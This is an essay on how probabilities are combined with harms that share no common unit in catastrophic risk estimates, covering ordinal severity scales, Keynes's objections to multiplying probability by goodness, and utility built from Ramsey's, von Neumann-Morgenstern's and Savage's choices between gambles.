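# Combining Probabilities with Harms That Have No Common Measure in Catastrophic Risk Estimates

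## What it takes for probability times harm to mean something

A risk estimate usually combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Engineers, insurers and regulators often multiply the two, so that a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 1,000 lives counts as ten expected deaths. This works well enough when every harm is measured in the same unit. But suppose a report gives a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills a hundred million people and a 3% chance that a large country permanently loses the ability to govern itself. The loss of self-government is three times as likely, so if we multiply, the pandemic is the greater risk only if it is more than three times as bad. It is not obvious that "three times as bad" means anything when one harm is a number of deaths and the other is the loss of self-government.

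### Risk, severity and expected value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings of the word "risk". They include an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the probability of such an event, and its "expectation value", which is the probability multiplied by some measure of severity. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, introduced the expectation-value meaning into risk analysis, and some analysts now accept no other.

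Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, in whatever terms the analyst states it: deaths, dollars, a level on a list. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where the probabilities add up to 1. If only one harm is possible, and its absence counts as zero, the sum shrinks to the familiar product of probability and severity.

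Risk does not have to be defined as probability times harm, although multiplication is so common that it can look like part of the definition. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show that several procedures fit the word "combination". A regulator could multiply the two, or could assess severity first and estimate probabilities only for harms above some threshold of severity.

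Multiplying probability by harm does not settle which risk is worse, even when the harm has a clear unit. The encyclopedia's entry on risk compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, but someone especially concerned to avoid large disasters may still prefer the first risk. Both figures are valid as expected deaths, but using them to measure how bad the risks are requires the further judgement that fifty deaths are exactly fifty times as bad as one.

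### What different scales allow

Whether a multiplication makes sense depends on what the numbers stand for. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) gave the classification of measurement scales that most fields still use. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), his principle was to use only statistics that stay the same when we swap one legitimate set of numbers for another, such as inches for centimetres.

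The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order, so their differences and ratios mean nothing. For example, geologists rank the hardness of minerals by which one scratches which, and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well.

An interval scale adds meaningful differences, but its unit and zero are conventions, as Luce and Suppes (1974) explain in *Theory of Measurement* with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Ratios of temperatures on these scales therefore depend on which one is used. The Fahrenheit reading on a 90 °F day is twice that on a 45 °F day, but in Celsius the same two days are at 32.2 and 7.2 degrees, a ratio of about four and a half. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* remarks that science has little use for statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale.

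On a ratio scale, such as mass, only the unit is arbitrary. Ten kilograms is twice as much as five, and the ratio is the same in pounds. Luce and Suppes describe how to construct such a scale. The measurer picks a unit, such as a foot rule, and lays copies of it end to end until they match the object's length. Counting deaths works similarly, but nobody has a comparable procedure for losses of self-government.

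### Relabelling the severity levels

Many organisations rate severity in levels from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and then treat the level as a number. Suppose risk A has probability 0.1 and severity level 4, while risk B has probability 0.3 and severity level 2. The products are 0.4 and 0.6, so B seems worse. Replacing each level k with 10 to the power k keeps the levels in the same order and adds no information about either harm, but the products become 1,000 for A and 30 for B, so A now seems worse by a factor of more than thirty.

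Numberings less extreme than powers of ten can also change the result. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021), a critique of the grids that set likelihood against severity, collects several ways of numbering the same five levels. Depending on which one is used, risk A scores higher than risk B, lower, or the same.

| Numbers for the five levels | Product for A | Product for B | Larger product |
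|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.8 | 1.2 | B |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | tie |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 0.8 | 0.6 | A |
| 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 | 1,000 | 30 | A |

A little algebra shows what is missing. With positive severities, A has the larger product exactly when

severity of A ÷ severity of B > 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3.

The rating list shows only that A's harm is the worse of the two, which means this ratio is above 1, but it could be 2 or 100. The analyst needs an exchange rate, meaning how much of one harm she judges as bad as a given amount of the other, and an ordinal scale doesn't provide one. The ranking reverses at the break-even exchange rate of 3.

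Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, criticises a draft security standard for industrial control systems that multiplied a likelihood level by an impact level. He asks what B times C would mean if the draft had labelled its levels A to E.

The practice continues despite the criticism. In failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method, a team multiplies ratings for severity, occurrence and detectability into a "risk priority number". The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), written by specialists in particle-beam cancer treatment, uses the method but concedes in an appendix that ratio statements such as "twice the risk" lack formal validity when the ratings do not correspond to well-defined intervals. Krisper also objects that the method's ten severity ranks run from annoyance through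 the failure of secondary and primary functions to the failure of safety, which treats different kinds of effects as amounts of a single thing.

A coarse scale can still support multiplication if the ratios between its levels are known. If each severity level stands for ten times as many deaths as the level below, an analyst can convert the levels back to deaths and multiply those by the probabilities. If the likelihood levels also increase by a factor of ten, adding the two ranks orders the risks as the true product would, up to the width of the bands, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Krisper's claim that all such combinations lack a mathematical foundation is too harsh for that case, though it holds for scales whose levels are only words.

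### Where zero sits

A product taken alone also depends on where zero is placed on the severity scale. Suppose the probabilities are still 0.1 and 0.3, the severities are 8 and 2, and differences between severities are now meaningful, so the scale is an interval scale. The products are 0.8 and 0.6. Adding 10 to every severity is as legitimate as moving the zero of a thermometer, but it changes the products to 1.8 and 3.6, which reverses their order.

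A single product of probability and severity leaves out the value for "no harm", which has also moved, from 0 to 10. Comparing the expected severity of each whole option includes it. Option A is a 10% chance of the harm and a 90% chance of no harm, so after the shift its expected severity is 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.8. Option B's is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 10 = 10.6. Both figures have risen by exactly 10, so A's is still higher by 0.2. In general, since the probabilities of an option's outcomes add up to 1, adding a constant to the severity of every outcome adds the same constant to the expected severity of every option.

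An interval scale is enough for choosing between policies, provided that the analyst lists all the outcomes of each. Claiming that one risk is twice as large as another, outside a comparison of policies, requires a scale on which zero means no harm. That zero is obvious for deaths but much less obvious for the loss of a valuable future, because the size of the loss depends on which future we treat as undamaged.

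### Units, rankings and inexact probabilities

Arguments about such estimates tend to conflate three difficulties: harms that have no common unit, options that nobody can rank, and probabilities that have no exact number.

The term "incommensurable", meaning without a common unit, has its root in Greek geometry. Luce and Suppes trace the theory to Eudoxus and Theaetetus, who dealt with pairs of lengths like the side and the diagonal of a square. These are in the ratio of 1 to √2, so no unit, however small, goes into both a whole number of times. The diagonal is still plainly longer than the side, so quantities without a common measure can still be ordered. In ethics, Andersson and Hsieh (2021), in *Incommensurable Values*, likewise call values such as liberty and equality incommensurable if one cannot reduce them to a common measure. Money is the usual candidate for a measure, and Gasiola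 and colleagues observe that it suits the right to property far better than freedom of expression or the rule of law. Courts do set prices where no market exists, though these may not measure the harm. For example, an EU court awarded one man €400 because the European Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data.

Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good either. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the standard example, a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and they do not seem equal either. If they were equal, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it the better choice, and it does not seem to. Philosophers disagree about what the example establishes and about the vocabulary. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, writes that the word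 "incommensurable" covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The current text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for the relation between Raz's two careers, while Andersson and Hsieh's 2021 abstract called that relation incomparability.

Incommensurability matters more when outcomes are uncertain. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's *Incommensurable Values* held that incomparability threatens rational choice, while incommensurability is "mostly of theoretical interest". That is plausible only when outcomes are certain, because a person can then avoid the worse one without knowing how much worse it is. Someone may be sure that human extinction is worse than a lasting dictatorship but have no idea how many times worse. If she faces a 1% chance of extinction and a 3% chance of dictatorship, she cannot say which product of probability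 and harm is larger. Her ranking settles the matter only when the worse harm is also at least as likely.

A percentage means little unless the event and period are stated. If each use of a product has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in a million independent uses is about 63%. Even when the event is defined, the evidence may support only a range. The encyclopedia's entry on risk gives the example of rain tomorrow with a probability "between 0.1 and 0.4". Using a range or set of values in place of one number is called imprecise probability. For catastrophes without precedent, the result can depend mostly on the choice of method. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a frequentist, who derives probability from observed frequencies, may assign zero to an event that has never happened, while a Bayesian, who starts with a prior degree of belief, will not.

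If a probability is known only as a range, the break-even exchange rate is also a range. Suppose the probability of risk A is between 0.05 and 0.2, and that of risk B is 0.3. The two risks then have equal expected harm if A's harm is 6 times as bad as B's at the low end of A's range, or 1.5 times as bad at the high end. A person who judges A's harm to be four times as bad as B's can't tell which risk has the greater expected harm, even though her exchange rate is firm.

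Each difficulty can occur without the others. A new virus may have no exact probability of spreading even though everyone counts its harm in deaths. A fair coin toss has exact probabilities even if its two possible outcomes are losses that share no unit.

### What an honest figure claims

Braband's sharpest criticism of the draft standard was that it involved "pseudo-quantification pretending unjustified accuracy". A risk figure is honest, by contrast, when whoever publishes it claims no more than the evidence and the value judgements behind it support. An analyst who reports a score of 0.6 from a severity level of 2 fails this test, even if they believe the score, because they have asserted a ratio that nobody measured or chose. "About three expected deaths a year, on the accident record of the last decade" can be honest. So can "worse than the alternative for anyone who thinks this harm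 more than three times as bad", which states the value judgement openly.

In 1921, John Maynard Keynes doubted that one may in general multiply goodness by probability. The most ambitious reply builds a single scale for all outcomes from a person's choices between gambles. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made this approach precise in 1944. Economists and safety regulators more often convert harms into a common unit, such as money or lives, and defend the exchange rates they use. A more cautious approach ranks two options only when every acceptable exchange rate puts them in the same order. The remaining approach is to report or limit each harm separately, in its own terms.

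## Keynes's objection to multiplying probability by goodness

In chapter 26 of *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) traces the idea of weighing a good by its probability to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, a textbook by philosophers associated with the Port-Royal abbey near Paris. They opposed probabilism, a Jesuit doctrine that a person may do anything that has some chance, however small, of turning out for the best. One priest's approval gave an act some probability of being right, no matter how many other priests condemned it. The Port-Royal philosophers replied that anyone deciding what to do must consider both how good or bad the possible results are and how likely each is, and must look at all of these in proportion.

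Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote that goodness and probability are unlike each other, and that an estimate combining them is like a rectangle, whose size depends on both its length and its breadth. Keynes credits him with the earliest conception of "mathematical expectation", the older name for expected value. Leibniz wanted courts to use it. If two people claimed the same sum of money and one claim was twice as probable as the other, he thought the court should divide the sum two to one. Keynes found this sensible but knew of no court that had tried it.

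Probability and goodness are different kinds of quantity, but that alone does not prevent us from multiplying them. Physicists multiply speed by time to get distance. We can calculate a rectangle's area because we can measure both of its sides. If we know only that one rectangle is longer and another is broader, we cannot tell which has the larger area.

By the time Keynes wrote, ethical theorists had proposed choosing the action with the highest expected goodness. Keynes objects that this procedure treats goodness as a numerical quantity that can be added up, and treats every probability as a number. He also objects that it ignores how much evidence lies behind a probability, and that it ignores risk, so that an even chance of heaven or hell counts as exactly as desirable as the certainty of something mediocre. He mainly attacks the assumption that probabilities are numbers. He doubts that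 goodness is numerical and additive, but grants it for the sake of argument because the question would take him too far from his subject.

### Goods that do not add up

The doubt about adding goods concerns what philosophers of the time called organic goodness. A whole is organic in this sense if its value can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Keynes saw that this idea, taken to its limit, would make practical reasoning impossible. If only the universe as a whole had a value, improving one part of it would give us no reason, not even a probable one, to think the whole was any better. As a compromise, he suggested that the goodness of one person's life, or of several people who are conscious of each other, may be organic, while larger totals can still be sums.

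He needed some assumption of this kind for his reply to the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore had argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that an action's effects continue through an infinite future, and that we can foresee only the beginning of it. He concluded that we cannot call any action even probably right unless we have reason to believe that its later effects will not generally reverse the balance. Keynes answered that we can have a probability without having certainty. Suppose that one action does more good than another in the near future, and that we cannot tell their distant effects apart. The principle of indifference treats alternatives as equally probable when we know of no reason to prefer any of them, so the distant effects favour neither action. The action with the better near effects is therefore probably the better one.

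This reply works if our ignorance of the far future is complete, but often it is not. Someone may have one kind of reason to think a policy will help people in two centuries and a quite different kind of reason to think it will harm them. Because she has evidence, she can't use the principle of indifference to cancel the distant effects, and Moore's worry still applies. Keynes himself shows in chapter 4 of the same book that careless uses of the principle lead to contradictions.

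Even when goods can be added, their sum may not determine which action is right. The French mathematician Jean le Rond D'Alembert, writing about inoculation against smallpox, imagined a country that could secure the health of everyone else by sacrificing one citizen in five. The country would gain on average, but D'Alembert denied that any legislator had the right to order the sacrifice. Keynes thinks arguments like this qualify the simple doctrine that the right action is the one with the largest sum of expected benefits.

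### Probabilities without numbers

For Keynes, a probability is a logical relation between a conclusion and a body of evidence. It determines how strongly it is rational to believe the conclusion given that evidence. In chapter 3 he asks whether this strength can always be expressed as a number, and he begins with people who appear to put numbers on everything.

On 23 August 1912, underwriters at Lloyd's of London charged 60% of the sum insured for cover against Woodrow Wilson becoming president, 30% for William Howard Taft and 20% for Theodore Roosevelt. The rates added up to 110%, so a broker who sold equal cover against all three would keep 10% whoever won. Such rates can be profitable without being anyone's considered estimate of the candidates' chances. Lloyd's also quoted rates on the *Waratah*, a ship that had disappeared off South Africa, which moved between 75% and 83% as search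 parties set out and wreckage turned up. Keynes doubted that two equally intelligent brokers with the same evidence would always quote the same figure, and he thought any such figure was partly arbitrary.

In other cases the evidence shows whether a probability has risen or fallen, but not by how much. A characteristic mark on a painting makes it more likely that a certain artist painted it, but nobody can say that it is twice as likely. Similarly, a thunderstorm reduces a walker's chance of getting home alive. Keynes denies that this chance has an unknown number which statistics of deaths by lightning would reveal. He argues that a probability is relative to evidence, so the statistics would give the walker a new probability rather than reveal the old one.

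Sometimes we cannot even rank two probabilities. Keynes describes three scientific generalisations. One rests on more experiments than the others, another on experiments that vary the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and the third makes a wider claim. He thinks there is no answer to which is most probable. He also describes a person about to go for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. He argues that on some such occasions rain is neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and that it is rational "to allow caprice to determine us" when deciding whether to take an umbrella.

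Carabelli (2008), in *Economic theory after Keynes*, attributes these failures to differences in kind between the reasons being compared. Another experiment of the same sort gives us more of the same evidence, but a barometer reading and a black sky are not amounts of a single thing. On her reading, the obstacle lies in the reasons themselves, so reasoning more skilfully would not remove it.

Keynes pictures probabilities as points on paths that all run from impossibility to certainty. Points on one path have numbers from 0 to 1, while other paths diverge from it and sometimes cross it. We can compare two probabilities only if we can get from one to the other along a path without turning back. A probability that has no number can therefore be below a half. Zappia (2021), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 years*, reads such probabilities as ranges. Frank Ramsey, by contrast, argued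 in *Truth and Probability* (1926) that a person's willingness to bet gives her beliefs exact numbers.

The examples make it very plausible that evidence often fails to determine a number, but they do not show that a decision-maker is wrong to choose one, as judges and insurers regularly do. If she does, the number is partly her own decision, and she should not present it as something the evidence established.

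### Two rankings do not make a third

If a probability has no numerical value, neither does its product with the value of a good. Ranking the probabilities helps no more than ranking severities does. Suppose good X is worth 3, good Y is worth 2, and we know only that Y is more probable. If the probabilities are 0.2 for X and 0.4 for Y, the products are 0.6 and 0.8, so Y ranks higher. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, Y is still more probable, but the products are 0.9 and 0.8, so X ranks higher. If the goods are also only ranked, we have even less information. Keynes concludes that when the greater good is less probable, there may be no determinate answer as to which good we ought to pursue.

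Keynes still saw a problem with multiplying probability by goodness near the end of his life. Carabelli quotes a 1944 letter to the economist Werner Stark in which Keynes writes that our action ought to make the degree of preference multiplied by the degree of probability as high as possible, but that this has no logical meaning when neither factor is strictly quantitative. Keynes concedes more here than in his 1921 book, where he doubted that the product was the right guide even when both numbers exist.

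Keynes proposes judging the whole situation directly instead. Someone choosing between two policies would consider what each might achieve, how likely that is and how good the evidence is. She would then judge which policy she ought to adopt, without calculating the answer from separate judgements of each part. Carabelli calls such judgements organic because they are neither the sum nor the product of the judgements that go into them.

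### Thin evidence and long odds

Keynes's other two complaints would still apply even if every good and every probability had a number. Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of black and white balls, and another contains them in an unknown proportion, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but we know much more about the first urn. Keynes calls the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its weight. New relevant evidence always adds weight, even when it lowers the probability.

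Weight is different from reliability. A well-evidenced conclusion is no more likely to be true than a poorly evidenced one with the same probability, and the evidence about a proposition has the same weight for its denial. More weight doesn't always mean a smaller margin of error either. If new evidence rules out the middle values of a quantity and leaves only the extremes, we have more evidence but a wider margin of error.

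Keynes found it "highly perplexing" whether we ought to prefer the better-evidenced of two equal chances, and he was not sure that the weight of evidence had much practical importance. The obvious advice is to collect more evidence before acting, but he knew of no principle for deciding when to stop. The advice is also useless when little evidence is available, yet he felt that the thinness of the evidence should still count for something. Weights are also often no easier to compare than probabilities. One body of evidence outweighs another if it contains everything in the other and something more that is relevant, but two separate bodies of evidence may have no order.

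D'Alembert had doubts about risk similar to Keynes's. He accepted that our hopes should be greater when the prize is larger or more probable, but he saw no reason why they should increase in exact proportion to the probability rather than, say, to some power of it, or why we should simply add separate hopes together. Condorcet had defended the usual rule by arguing that it gives satisfactory results over a very large number of trials. Keynes objects that the theorem behind this defence does not apply in every case. The defence is weakest for choices people face only once, as with extinction.

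The Petersburg paradox shows how far the rule can go wrong. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one shilling if the first toss is heads, two if heads first comes on the second toss, four if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Each possible toss adds half a shilling to the expected value, so with no limit on the number of tosses, Paul ought to pay an infinite sum to play, but no sane person would. Keynes partly accepts the usual explanations, such as that Peter could not pay and that extra money matters less to someone who already has a great deal, but he thinks the risk is the main deterrent.

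### A formula for weight and risk

Keynes worked out what a numerical correction might look like. Let A be the amount of good that may result, p its probability, and q = 1 − p the probability of getting nothing. Then

E = pA

R = p(A − E) = pqA = qE

where E is the expected value and R is the risk. Keynes explains R by treating E as the sacrifice worth making for the chance of A. The probability that the sacrifice is in vain is q, and so the risk is qE. In a footnote he imagines insuring this risk, then insuring the premium, and so on without end. For a good of 100 with a probability of 0.5, the stake and the premiums are 50 + 25 + 12.5 + …, which add up to 100, the full value of having the good for certain.

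A good of 1,000 with a probability of 0.05 also has an expected value of 50, but its risk is 47.5 instead of 25. To let risk and weight both affect the choice, Keynes defines a coefficient that takes the place of the probability:

c = 2pw / ((1 + q)(1 + w))

Here w is the weight of the evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The coefficient equals 1 when the good is certain and the weight is complete, and 0 when either the probability or the weight is 0.

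| Good A | Probability p | Expected value E | Risk R | Weight w | Corrected value cA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 1 | 33.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 47.5 | 1 | 25.6 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 22.2 |

When the evidence for both goods is complete (w = 1), the smaller, more probable good is preferable. If the weight of evidence for it drops to 0.5 while the other's stays at 1, the larger, less probable good becomes preferable. The two are equally preferable when the smaller good's weight is 0.625, so the choice depends on whether that weight is above or below 0.625. Nobody has a procedure for determining this, so w is no better founded than a severity level from 1 to 5.

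Keynes called the coefficient conventional, and right after defining it he wrote that a more complicated function of the probability was unlikely to solve the problem. He thought that judging how good something is and judging how probable it is both involve some direct insight, and that judging how strongly we ought to act may require a further insight with no simple relation to either. He had also lost the hope, which he associated with Condorcet, that numerical methods would gradually take over the moral sciences.

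The formula has another defect, which is that its ranking of harms can depend on how we describe them. For a 50% chance of a harm of 100 and a 5% chance of a harm of 1,000, both on complete evidence, the corrected values are again 33.3 and 25.6. The rare, large harm therefore looks like the lesser worry, and thinner evidence would reduce its corrected value further. If we instead describe the same prospects as chances of keeping something worth 100 or 1,000, the probabilities of keeping it are 0.5 and 0.95, and the corrected values are 33.3 and 904.8. These fall short of complete safety by 66.7 and 95.2, which makes the rare, large harm the greater worry. Ordinary expected value gives a loss of 50 for each prospect under either description.

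Zappia reads the coefficient more favourably, as an early version of what decision theorists now call a decision weight, a number that replaces the probability to allow for how confident we are in it. He also cites a 1938 letter to Hugh Townshend as evidence that Keynes was still interested in finding a rule for choice under uncertainty. Keynes may well have been, but the rule could not have been this one, because calculating c requires a number for p, and in the same letter Keynes repeats that probabilities themselves are not numerical, quite apart from their weight.

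### An infinite good

Multiplication causes a different problem when one of the goods is infinite. The Port-Royal philosophers held that the smallest chance of salvation is worth more than all the goods of this world combined, and the English bishop Joseph Butler argued similarly. Keynes mentions an emperor who became a Roman Catholic on these grounds. The emperor did not believe the doctrine but could not rule out the disaster that converting would protect him from.

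One of Keynes's answers is that an infinitesimal probability multiplied by an infinite good may be finite or even infinitesimal. This is correct but has limited use, because a chance of one in a trillion is tiny without being infinitesimal, and its product with an infinite good is still infinite. His better answer is that the argument does not help us choose between courses of action unless we have reason to think that one is more likely than another to lead to the infinite good. If every religion, and unbelief too, has some chance of leading to salvation, they all have the same infinite expected value, and we can distinguish them only by comparing their probabilities.

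### What disciplines a direct judgement

If we decide by direct judgement instead of arithmetic, we need something to keep that judgement from being a prejudice. Keynes knew this challenge from David Hume, who wrote that when we prefer one set of arguments to another, we merely follow our feelings about which is stronger. Keynes has a reasonable reply for judgements of probability, which is that they ultimately rest on intuition, but general rules control it. For example, two uncertain claims cannot be more probable together than either is alone, and another independent piece of favourable evidence always makes a conclusion more probable.

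Chapter 26 provides much less for judgements about the whole situation. It supports one rule, that an option is better if it offers a greater good with higher probability, less risk and fuller evidence. This rule can identify gross mistakes, but it doesn't settle hard choices, which are hard because no option is better in all of these respects. Carabelli compares Keynes's idea of reasonableness to Aristotle's *phronesis*, the practical wisdom to judge well in particular circumstances without deducing the answer from general principles. The comparison explains what sort of ability Keynes had in mind, but not how an outsider could tell whether someone has it.

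Keynes's own treatment of the brokers at Lloyd's makes the difficulty worse. He concluded that their figures were partly caprice, because two equally intelligent brokers might quote different figures on the same evidence. By the same reasoning, officials' verdicts on a whole situation would be partly caprice, because two equally intelligent officials might reach opposite verdicts. Keynes came close to admitting this in his letters to Townshend, quoted by Carabelli, where he wrote of millions of cases in which we cannot even rank the alternatives. We then fall back on habit, instinct or will to avoid the fate of Buridan's ass, which starved because it had no reason to prefer one bale of hay to another. That is harmless when someone is deciding about an umbrella, but much harder to accept when someone is deciding what risk of catastrophe other people must bear.

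A lawsuit that Keynes describes in chapter 3 suggests a partial remedy. In 1911 a woman sued over a *Daily Express* beauty competition that about 6,000 people had entered by sending in photographs. She was one of 50 finalists from whom Seymour Hicks was to choose 12 winners, but she had not had a fair opportunity to present herself to him. Her chance depended on his taste and on her having come first in her district, and nobody could put a number on either. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Vaughan Williams used the average chance, 12 in 50, or about one in four. He knew that this left out some of the evidence, but he explained how he had arrived at the figure, so anyone who disagreed could see what to dispute.

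The crude figure can also be used to check the jury's award of £100. If a 12-in-50 chance is worth £100, the prize must be worth about £417, but Keynes remarks in a footnote that nobody could fairly have valued it as high as £400. The award needs explaining even if the woman's chance was only roughly 12 in 50.

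## Measuring all harms on one scale built from choices between gambles

Keynes assumed that we need numbers for how probable a good is and how good it is before we can multiply them. In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey instead derived both numbers from a person's preferences between bets. If this works, we don't have to ask whether belief and value can be multiplied, because the multiplication is part of how we measure them.

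### Ramsey's bets

Ramsey needed a bet whose odds he could know before he had assigned any numbers to a person's beliefs or preferences. He used a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, which he called ethically neutral. Whether a coin landed heads is usually ethically neutral, but whether a child has recovered from an illness is not ethically neutral for the child's mother, because she wants the child to have recovered whatever she has bet.

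Suppose she prefers a holiday to a week at work. We offer her "a holiday if the coin landed heads, work if it landed tails", or the same bet with the outcomes swapped, and she has no preference. Her degree of belief in heads must then be one half, by a derivation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* sets out. If p is her degree of belief, and h and w are the values of the holiday and of work, her indifference means that

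ph + (1 − p)w = pw + (1 − p)h

which simplifies to (2p − 1)(h − w) = 0. She doesn't value the two outcomes equally, so h − w isn't zero, and p has to be one half.

Ramsey could now use the coin to measure value. If she is indifferent between a quiet week at home and an even bet on the holiday or work, the value of the week at home is halfway between theirs. Repeating this within each half gives quarters, eighths and so on. More generally, A exceeds B by as much as C exceeds D if she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails". This produces an interval scale, like Celsius.

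Once Ramsey had values, he could measure her degree of belief in anything else. Suppose three outcomes have values of 0, 30 and 100, and she is indifferent between getting the middle one for certain and taking a gamble that gives her the best if it rains tomorrow and the worst if it doesn't. Her degree of belief in rain is then 30 ÷ 100, or 0.3.

Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls the theorem behind this procedure "somewhat incomplete" and offers a new one that does without ethically neutral propositions. Ramsey also didn't refute Keynes's claims about evidence. Patrick Suppes, in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* (2006), points out that the argument against Keynes is psychological: Ramsey simply does not perceive the logical relations Keynes described. Ramsey's method measures how strongly someone believes that it will rain, and two people with the same evidence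 may get different numbers, like the brokers at Lloyd's. Ramsey showed that a person with sufficiently orderly preferences has numerical beliefs, whether or not the evidence determined them.

### What the axioms require

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as in a lottery, and worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for expected value to describe them. Completeness requires that, of any two gambles, she prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Continuity, as *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* puts it, requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. This rules out any outcome so bad that nothing could outweigh even the smallest chance of it.

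The independence axiom requires a person choosing between two gambles to ignore whatever the gambles have in common. If she would rather lose a bridge than a hospital, she must also prefer a 1% chance of losing the bridge to a 1% chance of losing the hospital, as long as what happens in the other 99% of cases is the same for both.

A person satisfies these axioms exactly when we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, give a proof that a computer can check. Her preferences fix the utilities except for their zero and unit, so we can multiply them all by the same positive number, or add the same constant to each, without changing how they rank the gambles.

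A person's choices between gambles define utility in this sense. In an example from the encyclopedia article *Expected utility hypothesis*, having no apples has a utility of 0 and having two has a utility of 3. If someone is indifferent between one apple and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of two apples and otherwise none, one apple has a utility of 2, because ⅔ × 3 = 2. If she had been indifferent at a one-third chance, it would have had a utility of 1. Her utility for one apple is whatever number makes the multiplication agree with her choice, not a separate measurement of how much she enjoys apples.

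This answers several of Keynes's objections. If someone prefers a mediocre certainty to an even chance of heaven or hell, the certainty gets a utility above the midpoint between the other two. His doubt about adding up goods doesn't arise, because each outcome is a whole state of affairs, and the theorem never adds together the goods within it. The theorem also doesn't depend on Condorcet's argument about a large number of trials. Its axioms apply to a single choice, so they apply to extinction as much as to a bet that someone makes every day.

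The case for multiplying is therefore as strong as the case for the axioms. Transitivity is hard to give up, since a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the option she started with and less money. Independence is also supported by a good argument. Suppose a draw decides whether she will face the choice between the bridge and the hospital. If she would choose differently before the draw and after it, she will want to abandon her plan when the choice arises.

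Even so, many people violate independence. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example. People often prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller. Defenders can save the axiom by replying that missing out on a certain million is a worse outcome than just getting nothing, with its own utility. But if we may redescribe outcomes whenever someone violates the axiom, it no longer rules out any choices.

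### Probabilities from preferences

Unlike lotteries, catastrophes don't come with stated odds. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that, like Ramsey's, doesn't require the odds to be given. He described a decision as a table whose rows are the available acts, whose columns are possible states of the world, and whose entries are the outcomes. Thoma illustrates this with someone deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. If a person's preferences between acts satisfy Savage's axioms, she ranks the acts by expected utility. Her preferences determine a single set of probabilities for the states, and they again determine her utilities except for the choice of zero and unit.

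The probabilities come from her choices between bets. Suppose we offer her a prize if there is a flood this year, or the same prize if there is a drought. If she chooses the flood, she treats it as more probable. If she would also rather bet on the flood than on three heads in a row, but prefers two heads in a row to the flood, her probability for the flood is between 1/8 and 1/4. Bets on longer sequences of tosses narrow the range further.

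Savage's axioms do not allow preferences between gambles to depend on what Keynes called the weight of evidence. Suppose someone would rather bet on black from Keynes's evenly mixed urn than on black from the urn with unknown proportions, and the same for white. On Savage's theory, her first preference implies that her probability of black from the unknown urn is below one half, and her second implies the same for white. Those two probabilities must add up to 1, so she is irrational on this theory. Yet many people have both preferences, and having little evidence about the unknown urn seems an intelligible reason for them.

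### Putting extinction and 100,000 deaths on one scale

To score a harm, decision analysts use a question called the standard gamble. Fix no harm at 0 and human extinction at 1, so that higher numbers are worse. This uses up the free choice of zero and unit. Then ask someone what chance q of extinction, with no harm otherwise, would be exactly as bad as the certain loss of 100,000 lives. The severity s of that loss must satisfy

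s = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

so if she answers "one in a million", the loss scores 0.000001.

About eight billion people are alive, so if she cared only about their deaths, and in proportion to the number, she would have answered about one in 80,000. Her answer of one in a million means she considers extinction more than twelve times worse than those deaths alone would make it. Presumably she is also counting future generations, or something else that would be lost.

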